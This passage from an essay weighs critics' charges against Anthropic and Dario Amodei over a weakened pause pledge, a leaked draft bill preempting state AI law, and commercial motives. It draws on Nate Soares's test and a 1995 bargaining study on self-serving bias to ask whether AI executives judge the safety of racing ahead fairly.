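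Some of their accusations hold up better than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but it published the new policy and explained its reasons, so the signers are wrong to say it did this "quietly". Their charge of self-serving lobbying has some support. Anthropic gave congressional offices a draft bill, later leaked, that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer such a bill at all. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, which is a better position than the draft's.

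Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but says his concern takes "a back seat" to his commercial ambitions, because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. But that is weak evidence of self-interest, because any company that adopts a precaution first will gain from a law that makes its rivals adopt it too. Amodei similarly argues in his own defense that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every sacrifice Anthropic has made.

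Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, proposes a more demanding test in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others, but he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary. By this test, Amodei's proposals for speed limits and a deal with China count in his favor, though his years of asking mainly for a longer American lead count against him.

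Sincere people can still reason in their own favor. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a real lawsuit over a road accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to agree on a payment. When the players learned their roles before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterward. The players who knew their roles first had apparently read the evidence in the way that suited them, without meaning to. AI executives already know their roles when they judge whether staying ahead is safer, so they may be prone to the same bias.

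For most of that time, leaders' beliefs and their financial interests both favored speed, so their speed doesn't show which motivated them. The November delay is more informative because Anthropic slowed down even though both the old argument for staying ahead and its commercial interest favored pressing on.
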